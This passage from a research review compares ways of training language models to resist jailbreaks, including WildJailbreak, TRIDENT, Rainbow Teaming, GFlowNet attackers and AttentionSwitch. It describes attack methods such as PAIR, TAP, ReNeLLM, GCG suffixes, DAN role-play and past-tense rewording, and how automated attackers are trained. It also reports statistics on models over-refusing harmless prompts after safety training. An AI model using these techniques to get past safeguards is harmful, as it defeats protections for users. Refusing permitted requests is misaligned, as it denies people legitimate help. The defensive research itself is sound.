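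The judge was Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier from Meta. Five team members checked it by labelling responses to 1,000 prompts, with three people on each. The judge agreed with them on 77.67% of the responses that they didn't mark as uncertain. The labellers agreed with one another slightly less often, at 75.48%, so many of the disagreements probably involved unclear cases. Agreement was also strong on illegal weapons and substances, one of the test topics.

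Judging mistakes that affect every model equally would shift the attack success rates without changing the models' order. But the team also used the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to select the preferred answers for training, so the trained models may have learned to answer in ways it tends to rate as safe. The large drops from the original models are probably real, but a gap of a few points between training on four styles and on eight would be much harder to trust.

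Adding examples also made some models refuse more harmless prompts. The larger Llama model refused more than 20% of them after training on close to 4,000 examples, while the refusal rates of the other three models stayed fairly stable. The team then applied the same templates to additional requests to create up to 100,000 examples, and trained two of the models on them. After training on 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused up to 35% of harmless prompts in one test set and 70% in a harder one. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

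Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also found that mixing general-purpose preference data into the training set weakened resistance in every combination they tried, and they advise developers against it. The past-tense experiment gives a reason for caution about this advice, because ordinary data weakened resistance there too but also prevented over-refusal. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not report over-refusal for their mixtures.

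### Small samples and added attack methods

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, found that a much smaller training set could be enough when the model also learned a procedure for judging its own answers. In their method, Answer-Then-Check, the model briefly summarizes the answer it would give, compares the summary with a safety policy, and then either answers or refuses. The user sees only the final reply. The method is based on the idea that a draft of the answer usually reveals the purpose of a disguised prompt.

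The full training set has 80,426 examples. More than half are harmless prompts, many of them written to look like jailbreaks so as to limit over-refusal. The 22,763 disguised harmful prompts come from four sources:

| Source | Disguised harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, a collection based on tactics from real users | 15,050 |
| PAP, which uses persuasion | 3,999 |
| PAIR, in which a language model writes and refines the attack | 3,359 |
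| GPTFuzzer, which varies templates written by people | 355 |

Cao and colleagues drew random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. The model trained on 500 examples performed comparably to one trained on the full set, which is 160 times larger. A random subset keeps the sources in roughly the same proportions as the full set, so 500 examples would include, on average, about 94 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, 25 from PAP, 21 from PAIR and two from GPTFuzzer. The comparison therefore comes close to testing the effect of quantity alone.

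However, the model went through each small subset 15 times and the full set only twice. The small subsets still involved far less training in total, about 7,500 presentations of an example compared with 161,000. If 500 examples repeated 15 times can do nearly as well as 80,000, some of Egida's improvement up to 2,000 examples may also have come from additional training. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different methods and models.

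The tests of the small subsets also used mostly familiar attacks. They consisted of plain requests, PAP, PAIR prompts written in advance against another model, and DeepInception, which buries the request in nested fiction. Only DeepInception was absent from the training sources, and it was an easy test for this method. The experiment therefore shows that a few dozen examples of a known attack type can do much to protect a model against that type, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar types.

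In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues changed the sources of the training examples. They removed every PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer prompt, which left about 63,000 examples, all but a few from WildJailbreak. They trained the same Qwen model on these and compared it with the model trained on the full set. The table gives attack success rates, as scored by two judges, for three attack methods that neither training set included.

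| Attack method | Llama Guard: 63,000 examples | Llama Guard: full set | HarmBench classifier: 63,000 examples | HarmBench classifier: full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 25.6% | 14.4% | 21.1% | 9.9% |
| ReNeLLM | 26.2% | 15.3% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| DeepInception | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that more varied jailbreaks in training improve resistance to unseen methods. But the full set is also 27% larger and contains 51% more disguised harmful prompts. Size is an unlikely explanation, because cutting the set to 500 examples in their subset experiment weakened resistance only slightly. That argument would be stronger if they had tested the small subsets on TAP and ReNeLLM, where quantity might matter more.

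The unseen methods also differ in how closely they resemble the attacks used in training. TAP is very similar to PAIR. In both, a language model writes prompts and revises them in response to the target's answers, and TAP mainly adds a branching search that pursues several lines of attack at once. The 3,359 PAIR attacks used in training therefore include many prompts like those TAP produces, so the improvement against TAP is weak evidence of resistance to new types.

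ReNeLLM is a better test because it nests a request inside another task, which is less similar to persuasion or PAIR's revisions. The added methods lowered its success rate by 11 points according to Llama Guard and by 4 points according to the HarmBench classifier. The smaller figure is probably safer to rely on, because Llama Guard also helped filter the training data. DeepInception left almost no room for improvement, so its result isn't evidence for or against variety.

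Adding relatively few examples of a missing attack type may make a model much more resistant to it. GPTFuzzer attacks had a success rate of 24.9% against the model trained without them and 4.2% against the model trained on the full set, according to the HarmBench classifier. The full set contained only 355 harmful and 424 harmless GPTFuzzer prompts. However, it also added PAP and PAIR examples, which may have contributed to the drop. The GPTFuzzer training prompts came from ten templates, and the test attacks may have resembled them.

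The training method also mattered. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 262,000 WildJailbreak prompts left an average attack success rate of 21.5% over plain requests and seven attack methods, again according to the HarmBench classifier. Answer-Then-Check training on the 63,000 examples left a rate of 12.1%. Cao and colleagues write that Answer-Then-Check did better against every method, but in their figures GPTFuzzer succeeded only 0.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 24.9% after Answer-Then-Check training without GPTFuzzer examples.

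Training on the full set made the Qwen model more resistant to jailbreaks without increasing over-refusal. Its average refusal rate across three sets of harmless prompts fell from 7.1% to 5.5%. The many harmless prompts in the training data probably helped, which is further reason to doubt Egida's advice to leave safe data out.

### Choosing the most varied examples

A developer who can train on only 100 attack examples can still choose which ones to use. In work on model-native skills, Kang and colleagues tested whether a deliberately varied selection does better than a random one of the same size. Their method, AutoSkill, measures variety using a model's activations.

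AutoSkill starts from the layer-15 activations at the last token of each of the team's 1,494 jailbreak prompts. The team chose that position because the next token, the first of the model's reply, largely determines whether the model complies or refuses.

An activation vector has thousands of coordinates, so the team reduced that number with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference, and so on. The team kept 25 directions, so each prompt i became a point zᵢ with 25 coordinates.

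AutoSkill then builds the training set with farthest-point selection. If S is the set of prompts chosen so far, the next one is the prompt i outside S that maximises

min over j in S of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖.

The rule measures the distance from each remaining prompt to its nearest neighbour among the prompts already chosen, then picks the prompt with the largest distance. Suppose five prompts lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the developer can take three. Starting from 0, the rule picks 10, the farthest point. The prompts at 1 and 9 are now each 1 away from a chosen prompt, while the prompt at 2 is 2 away, so the rule picks 2. The chosen set covers both ends of the line without taking near-duplicates such as 9 and 10.

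The rule selects prompts by the distance between their activations, whatever causes that distance. It will pick an odd prompt that no attacker would use if its activations are far from the rest, and it may pick two prompts that use the same disguise because they are about different subjects. An advantage over random choice could therefore come partly from a wider range of harmful requests.

Kang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 50 to 100 attacks, chosen either by AutoSkill or at random, and added two harmless prompts for every attack. They trained the models to answer each attack with one of 20 standard refusals. They then sent the models 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and counted explicit refusals.

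| Attack examples | AutoSkill | Random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 16 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 12 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 23 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 35 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 15 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 37 |

AutoSkill led at every size, but the number of examples had a much larger effect. With 100 attacks, selecting them with AutoSkill instead of at random added 37 refusals, or 1.9% of the test prompts. Increasing the random sample from 50 to 100 attacks added 336 refusals, or 16.8%. Most of that increase came between 50 and 60 attacks, which looks more like a threshold for learning to refuse at all than a steady benefit from more data. Even so, increasing the random sample from 60 to 100 added 85 refusals, more than twice AutoSkill's largest lead.

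The table also shows that, between 70 and 90 examples, selecting with AutoSkill had about the same effect as adding ten randomly chosen examples. AutoSkill with 70 examples matched random choice with 80, at 402 refusals, and AutoSkill with 80 matched random choice with 90, at 437.

That estimate is uncertain because the results have no error ranges, and another random sample might have closed a gap of 20 or 30 refusals. The consistent lead is also weaker evidence than six independent wins would be. If farthest-point selection starts from the same prompt each time, its set of 60 is its set of 50 plus ten more, so a lucky early choice would improve every later result.

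The refusal counts exclude evasive but harmless replies, so the remaining 1,500 replies were not all harmful. The test contained only harmful prompts, so it could not show whether refusals of harmless requests also increased.

The comparison is also between two varied samples. Both came from the same pool, whose 32 source papers cover methods including ciphers, rarely used languages, pictures made of text characters and appeals to authority. If each paper had supplied an equal share of the pool, a random sample of 50 would include prompts from about 26 papers, and a sample of 100 from about 31. AutoSkill spread the examples somewhat more evenly. A developer whose examples all come from one or two methods could gain far more from variety than these figures suggest, or far less if the methods overlap inside the model.

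### What each experiment held fixed

None of these experiments compared one attack type with many while keeping the harmful requests, the number of examples and the amount of training the same. Egida's test of variety comes closest in purpose, but its totals are uncertain. The subset and budget experiments suggest that more examples help when the collection already mixes attack types, up to a point that varied from a few hundred to a few thousand examples. The strongest sign that adding attack types helps against unseen ones is the ReNeLLM result in the Answer-Then-Check study, but the size of the training set changed there too.

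| Experiment | Varied on purpose | Held fixed | Also changed, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense repair (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | Number of ordinary conversations | The 394 attack examples and their single type | Total amount of data |
| Egida, volume (Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues) | Number of examples | Pool of styles and topics | Probably the number of weight adjustments |
| Egida, variety (Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues) | Number of styles or topics | Test set and judge | Total examples may have grown with variety |
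| Answer-Then-Check, subsets (Cao and colleagues) | Number of examples | Sources, in roughly equal proportions | 15 passes through the small sets, 2 through the full set |
| Answer-Then-Check, sources (Cao and colleagues) | Presence of PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer | Model and format of the answers | 27% more examples with the added methods |
| AutoSkill, selection (Kang and colleagues) | How the team chose the attacks | Number of attacks, pool and share of harmless prompts | Possibly the range of harmful requests |
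| AutoSkill, budget (Kang and colleagues) | Number of attacks | Pool and selection rule | Harmless prompts doubled, and larger samples probably covered more attack methods |

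## Training sets built for variety

Some researchers build training sets for variety by collecting tactics from real users, disguising the same requests in several ways, or training a second model to search for new attacks. Models trained on these sets usually resist more attacks than models trained on narrower ones. But these methods often add stronger attacks, more examples or better-written answers, any of which could also explain the improvement.

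### Tactics from real conversations

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) collected jailbreak tactics that ordinary chatbot users had invented on their own initiative. The team took prompts from exchanges flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool in two public conversation datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They sent these prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced a harmful answer.

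They then read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 went through the full set, separated each request from the wording that disguised it, and named the tactics it found, including any missing from the list. This gave 105,438 tactic descriptions, about six per prompt. Many described the same tactic, so a program grouped descriptions with similar embeddings into 5,688 clusters. One cluster covers putting a content warning before the harmful material, and another covers presenting the material as humour.

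The count of 5,688 attack types is generous, because two clusters may differ mainly in how GPT-4 worded their definitions. WildChat supplied 3,903 clusters and LMSYS-Chat-1M 2,526, so only about 741 (13% of the total) can have appeared in both. Either users know many more tactics than these logs captured, or the clusters are so narrow that examples of the same tactic usually end up in different ones. Three older safety training sets yielded only 66 to 84 clusters each, partly because the team sampled just 500 prompts from each.

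To make new attacks, the team drew two to seven tactics at random and had a language model rewrite a plain request using them. Two classifiers removed drafts that strayed from the request or became harmless. Since 5,688 tactics can form more than 16 million pairs, many combinations are probably new. New combinations matter because combined techniques were the strongest attacks in Wei and colleagues' early tests.

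The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with answers. It contains 82,728 disguised harmful prompts, 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, and 50,050 each of plain harmful and plain harmless requests. The team trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, on 300,000 general examples plus up to 50,000 from each part of WildJailbreak. The first three columns of results show attack success rates, and the third covers undisguised requests from HarmBench.

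| Parts of WildJailbreak used | New WildJailbreak attacks | DAN role-play prompts | Plain harmful requests | Refusals of harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 54.8% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| All four | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

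Training on plain requests did little against disguised ones. Adding harmless lookalikes to the disguised attacks nearly eliminated over-refusal, as expected. It also cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%. A model trained only on disguised harmful requests probably learns to refuse anything written in the style of WildJailbreak, which helps little against prompts in other styles. When half the prompts in that style are harmless, the model has to judge the request itself. The set with lookalikes was probably also twice as large, but more data of the same kind would not have reduced over-refusal.

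The 1.7% success rate applies to attacks from the same generator and pool of tactics as the training data, so it measures resistance to new examples of familiar types. DAN prompts are a somewhat harder test, although they circulated widely online and the chat logs probably include similar ones.

The team also trained a model on existing public safety data, which included DAN prompts. DAN attacks still succeeded against this model 27.3% of the time, and WildJailbreak attacks 67.7%. The more varied dataset gave better results, but the team suspects that this was partly because of the quality of the answers. Much of the older data consists of pairs in which one answer is better than the other but can still be poor.

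The team tested data size by mixing growing amounts of WildJailbreak into 150,000 general examples. Just 2,000 examples made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 to raise a combined score above 95%. That score averages resistance to harmful prompts with willingness to answer harmless ones. Egida's gains mostly came within 2,000 examples, and Cao and colleagues needed only 500. Those teams started from models that already had safety training, which probably explains much of the difference. A larger sample of WildJailbreak also contains more tactics and more combinations of them, so this experiment does not separate the effects of quantity and variety either.

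### Wording, intent and tactic

A training set can be varied in its vocabulary, its harmful subjects or its disguises. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested each separately. In its pipeline, a language model without safety restrictions generates scenarios in each of 14 categories of harm, then characters who might appear in them, such as a hacker or a dishonest politician, and then harmful requests in each character's voice. Filters then remove harmless and repetitive prompts, leaving the 26,311 requests that form TRIDENT-Core.

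For TRIDENT-Edge, the pipeline also disguises each request by rewriting it with six methods: ciphers, code, rarely used languages, the past tense, role-play personas and ReNeLLM. It picks one version at random and keeps that version only if it jailbreaks Llama 3.1 8B. This leaves 18,773 prompts, for which GPT-4o-mini wrote safe answers.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples from TRIDENT-Edge and on 3,000 from each of six other datasets. They also wrote new answers for four of the six, including WildJailbreak, in the same way as for TRIDENT. The study therefore controls for size and answer quality better than most comparisons of datasets do. Averaged over seven tests, the attack success rate was 7.3% after training on TRIDENT-Edge and 10.4% after training on WildJailbreak, the next lowest rate. These rates are low partly because an attack counted as successful only if the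 answer received the highest harm score.

However, the comparison may be unfair to WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak prompts that Wu and colleagues analysed averaged 24 tokens, but its disguised prompts often fill a paragraph, so their sample may have been mostly plain requests. One of the seven tests also came from TRIDENT-Edge, and WildJailbreak did better on two of the others.

To test the effect of wording, the team had a model rewrite TRIDENT-Core in simpler vocabulary while keeping each prompt's intent. Training on 3,000 original prompts cut the average attack success rate from 26.9% to 12.3%, while training on 3,000 simplified ones cut it to 19.0%. The two sets differ mainly in wording, though the rewriting may also have made some requests vaguer or milder. A third set, made of the most repetitive prompts, gave 19.1%, but choosing similar prompts also narrows the range of subjects.

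To test variety of intent, the team compared training on examples from two categories of harm with training on examples from all 14. The model trained on two categories was slightly safer in those two than the model trained on all 14. It was less safe in the other 12, though still safer than the original model.

The test of tactics comes close to the experiment missing from the studies of attack types and example counts. Wu and colleagues disguised the same TRIDENT-Core requests with the past tense alone, with ReNeLLM alone, and with TRIDENT-Edge's mix of six methods, then compared the results. The table shows attack success rates on the four tests that used jailbreaks, including JailbreakV, a collection of jailbreak prompts.

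| Test | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| Requests with role-play personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

The mixed set performed best in every comparison, but its largest lead was on persona prompts, which only it had covered. Against DAN and JailbreakV, it led the better single method by 5 or 6 points. Even this comparison doesn't test only unfamiliar attacks, because DAN is a kind of role-play.

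The past-tense result suggests that something besides variety helped. The model trained only on past-tense attacks failed on 12% of past-tense requests, while the model trained on the mix failed on 3%, although perhaps a sixth of its examples were in the past tense. The likely reason is TRIDENT-Edge's filter, which kept only disguises that had worked against Llama 3.1 8B, the model the team then trained. Against the chat version of that model, attacks made with any one method succeeded 5% to 11% of the time, while TRIDENT-Edge attacks succeeded 31% of the time. An unfiltered mix could not succeed more often than its most successful method, so the mixed set must have contained stronger attacks as well as more types.

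The mixed model's scores also match those in the comparison of datasets on every test the two comparisons share, so the team probably used one trained model for both. In that case, the mixed and single-method sets contain matching requests only if the single-method sets came from the same 3,000 requests.

### Searching for varied attacks

TRIDENT follows a fixed procedure, but a program can also search for attacks by trying prompts on a model and learning from its replies. A search that optimizes only for success tends to find one trick that works and repeat it. Two approaches are designed to prevent this.

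Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, make the search cover a grid of attack types. In their main experiments, the grid crosses ten categories of harm with ten attack styles, and each of its 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination. At each step, the program picks a stored attack and a different cell, usually one whose current attack is weak. A language model then rewrites the attack to fit the new cell. For example, it might turn a role-play prompt about planning a crime into a misspelled one about fraud. If the new version differs enough from the original, the program tries it on the target model. A judge compares the target's answers to the new attack and the cell's current one, and the program stores whichever attack produced the more harmful answer.

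After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B. The search did worse when it could not reuse attacks from other cells, so a trick that works for one subject is often a good starting point for another. The main limitation is that the researcher chooses the rows and columns, and nothing directs the search toward a style that isn't among them.

GFlowNet training (short for generative flow network) needs no such list. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, use it to train an attacker, a language model that writes attack prompts. Each prompt x earns a reward R(x), which is high when the target's answer is harmful and the prompt reads like natural language. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and the simplest way to do that is to write the single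 best prompt every time. A GFlowNet instead aims for

p(x) = R(x) / Z,

where p(x) is the probability of writing x and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, ordinary reinforcement learning would settle on the first. A GFlowNet would write them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. Training reduces the loss

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²,

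which is zero when the probability matches the target. Lee and colleagues add a second stage, in which a fresh copy of the attacker learns to imitate all the good prompts found along the way.

An attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, succeeded against the small model Gemma-2b-it with 98% of its prompts, but the prompts were nearly identical and worked on only one of ten other models. The two-stage GFlowNet attacker's prompts were much more varied. They succeeded 85% of the time on Gemma-2b-it and between 23% and 77% of the time on the other ten models.

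GFlowNets can lose variety too. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace much of the problem to Z. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so the program has to estimate Z during training, and a bad estimate can push the attacker towards a narrow group of prompts. Their solution is to compare prompts in pairs, with the loss

[log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

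Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise, and give no reward to gibberish, which harm classifiers sometimes score as mildly harmful. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, the ordinary GFlowNet produced about 18 clusters of distinct successful attacks in 1,024 tries, and the stable version 134. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time.

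### Testing defences against other generators

To be good sources of training data, these methods should produce attacks that teach a model to resist other generators' attacks too. Lee and colleagues trained six copies of Gemma-2b-it, each on 1,024 prompts from a different generator, with refusals that Gemma itself had written. The copy trained on two-stage GFlowNet prompts was the most resistant to attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, and none of the other five copies could withstand the GFlowNet attacks.

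Every copy was trained on the same number of prompts, with answers from the same source, but the attacks differed in strength. One of the rival generators, a reinforcement learning method with a bonus for novelty, had found no prompt that worked on Gemma, so its copy was trained to refuse prompts that Gemma already refused. REINFORCE is the more informative comparison because its prompts succeeded more often than the GFlowNet's. Its copy still failed, which shows that 1,024 near-duplicates of one strong attack are poor training data. But near-duplicates have almost no variety, so this result doesn't show how well 1,024 different examples of one attack type would have worked.

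Kwon and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the same fixed refusal as the answer to every attack. They also included Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that another team had trained with reinforcement learning. Each row of the table shows how often one generator's attacks succeeded, first on the original model and then on copies trained against each generator.

| Attacks from | Distinct successes on the original | Original model | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
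|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

The generator with the most distinct attacks also produced the best training data, which supports the case for variety, but the other three don't follow the pattern. Among those three, Stable-GFlowNet attacks succeeded least often against the copy trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts, the least varied set of the four. They succeeded most often against the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming prompts, which included almost twice as many distinct attacks as the GFlowNet set. Similarity between the training and test attacks explains these results better, since the two GFlowNets share most of their design and probably produce similar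 prompts.

Samvelyan and colleagues report that training on their own attacks improved resistance to unseen attacks and to a new round of Rainbow Teaming. Kwon and colleagues' figures clearly support the second claim but only weakly support the first. Kwon and colleagues developed a competing method, and they ran Rainbow Teaming on a much smaller model than its designers had used, so their figures are not conclusive.

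The GFlowNet attackers may vary the subject of their requests more than the type of attack. Lee and colleagues' attackers mostly write direct harmful requests, such as asking for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy, and the researchers leave jailbreak suffixes to future work. Kwon and colleagues start their attacker from similar requests and count clusters with embeddings that respond strongly to subject matter, so many of the 134 clusters may be undisguised requests on different subjects. If so, these results support training on a wide range of harmful requests more than training on many attack types.

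### Training attacker and defender together

An attacker trained against a fixed model keeps using whatever works on that model. If the model learns to resist while the attacker is still training, the attacker has to find different attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles. As attacker it rewrites a plain request from WildJailbreak, and as defender it answers the rewritten request. A classifier judges the exchange, and the model earns rewards in each role. Half the requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them.

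Liu and colleagues found that attacks stayed more varied when the attacker and defender learned together. Against a fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacker's attacks came to use just one of 35 listed tactics. When both learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

The benefit to the defender was less consistent. Liu and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model either through self-play or on a fixed set of attacks, adding the same kind of ordinary conversation data in both cases. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play, but DAN prompts succeeded about 10% of the time in both cases. Self-play also used about 50% more training samples, which may explain part of its advantage.

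Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for attacker and defender because they argue that a model able to write harmful attacks can't also be a safe defender. Their experiments with their method, AdvGame, include a better-controlled test. In one version, the attacker learned the required format but not how to succeed more often. It still wrote new prompts throughout, so the defender kept getting fresh examples. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on three fixed sets of jailbreaks.

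| Version | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Newest model generates the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against an improving attacker helped, though most of the gain over the original model came without one. An improving attacker produces stronger prompts as well as more varied ones, so variety could have contributed at most the 8-point difference on WildJailbreak. The full method also has the judge compare two answers side by side and generates text with a running average of recent versions of the model. Removing either of these features had a larger effect, raising the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by more than 20 points.

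Some of the protection carried over to a type of attack that AdvGame's attacker never wrote. The attacker writes only readable prose, yet the success rate of GCG's optimised suffixes against Qwen fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The success rate of PAIR, which does write prose, fell further, from 45.0% to 7.2%.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less clearly a success. Paulus and colleagues cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on it from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that it answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. It complied slightly more often with a separate set of harmless requests written without jailbreak styling. The model had apparently learned to treat jailbreak styling as a reason to refuse, much as Claude v1.3 seems to have done with role-play.

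## Defences trained on one attack type or on none

A developer would have little reason to build the large collections described above if training on one attack type protected a model against most others, or if plain harmful requests were enough. Some teams have trained on a single type and measured how well the model then resists other types. Others leave jailbreaks out of the training data and instead change how the model learns to handle a request, or which of its internal parts the training may alter. Several of these defences let through only a few per cent of the unfamiliar attacks in their tests. But most of those attacks came from fixed lists, and some of the models could already resist many of them without the defence.

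### Transfer between two kinds of suffix

In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, studied whether protection against one attack carries over to another, and whether it carries over better in larger models. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text in the same way, so they differ mainly in size. They turned the models into classifiers that decide, for example, whether an email is spam. An attack succeeds when it makes the classifier change a correct answer, so the experiment needs no judge.

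Both attacks in the study add ten tokens to the end of the text. The simpler one draws the tokens at random and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The other, GCG, searches for damaging tokens. Adversarial training started with 2,000 ordinary examples. In each round the team attacked the model, added 200 attacked examples to the training data and trained again.

Model size made a large difference when the team trained on random tokens and tested with GCG. On the spam task, GCG's success rate fell below 25% for the models with more than 100 million parameters after four rounds and at most 800 attack examples. For the best of the smaller models, it was still near 70% after ten rounds. Larger models also needed fewer examples to resist the attack they trained on. Howe and colleagues suggest that transfer may appear only at sufficient scale, and that still larger models might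 transfer protection to a wider range of attacks.

That extrapolation goes well beyond the two attacks, which choose their tokens differently but produce similar inputs. A classifier that learned to ignore ten tokens of gibberish at the end of an email would resist both. The largest model in the adversarial training runs also had only 909 million parameters, about an eighth of the size of the small chat models in the studies above. The experiments accompanying the suffix-length theorem provide better evidence that training on suffix attacks can protect against other types. In those experiments, such training halved the success rate of PAIR's prose attacks on one model.

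### Fifteen harmful examples

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, come close to the comparison missing from the earlier experiments, because they changed the number of attack types while keeping the number of examples the same. Their defence leaves all of the model's weights alone. It adjusts only some of the attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one part of the text to another. For each chosen head, it multiplies the head's output by

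α = exp[ log 5 · tanh( w·q/√d + b ) ],

where q is a vector of d numbers that the head computes at the current position in the prompt, and w and b are what the training learns. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the defence can weaken a head to a fifth of its normal strength or amplify it up to five times. Training also selects which 20% of the heads to adjust.

The training set has 15 harmless instructions paired with the model's own answers and 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals in the model's usual style. In the main version, the harmful prompts are five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people and five GCG attacks. The team also trained versions on 15 harmful prompts of a single kind, and tested every version on nine kinds of prompt, with 235 prompts of each kind. The table gives averages over five open chat models of 7 to 27 billion parameters.

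| Harmful training prompts | All nine kinds rejected | Human-written jailbreaks rejected | PAIR rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 97.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 11.4% |
| 5 of each | 96.6% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 10.1% |

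Training on plain requests alone worked about as well as training on the mixture (96.44% against 96.58% before rounding), and training on either kind of jailbreak alone worked slightly better. Mixing the training examples brought no measurable gain with this defence and budget.

Some of the differences probably come from which prompts happened to be chosen. The mixed set included five human-written jailbreaks, yet models trained on it rejected fewer such jailbreaks than models trained on plain requests alone. The gap was widest for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which rejected 72.8% after training on the mixed set and 93.2% after training on plain requests. With so few examples, one unhelpful prompt could have a large effect. The team trained the mixed version with three random seeds and got nearly the same averages, but if all three runs used the same 30 prompts, those averages don't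 measure how much the choice of prompts matters. The three kinds of prompt may also have disguised different requests.

Raising the number of harmful prompts from 15 to 60, still divided equally among the three kinds, increased the average rejection rate slightly, from 96.6% to 99.1%. Over-refusal also rose, from 10.1% to 13.0%.

The choice of defence had a much larger effect than either change to the data. When the team fine-tuned all the weights on the mixed set of 30 examples, the models rejected 96.1% of the attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless instructions, compared with 97.7% for AttentionSwitch models. A likely reason is that AttentionSwitch learns only tens of thousands of parameters, while fine-tuning can change billions. With so few parameters, a defence can hardly learn a separate response to each attack type, but it can strengthen the refusal that the model would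 already give to the same request without the jailbreak. Any kind of harmful prompt may be enough to train this stronger refusal.

### Why more plain requests may not be enough

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started from the base versions of Llama 3.1, which had no earlier safety training, and taught them to refuse plain harmful requests. They used two training sets, neither of which contained jailbreaks. The small set had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 helpful ones, and the large set had 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful ones.

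The table shows attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model. Self Cipher is a prompt that uses role-play and harmful sample answers to make the model respond as if the conversation were in code. The last two columns show results for a second training method, described below, on the same harmful requests.

| Test | Refusals, small set | Refusals, large set | Reasoning, small set | Reasoning, large set |
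|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Popular jailbreak templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |

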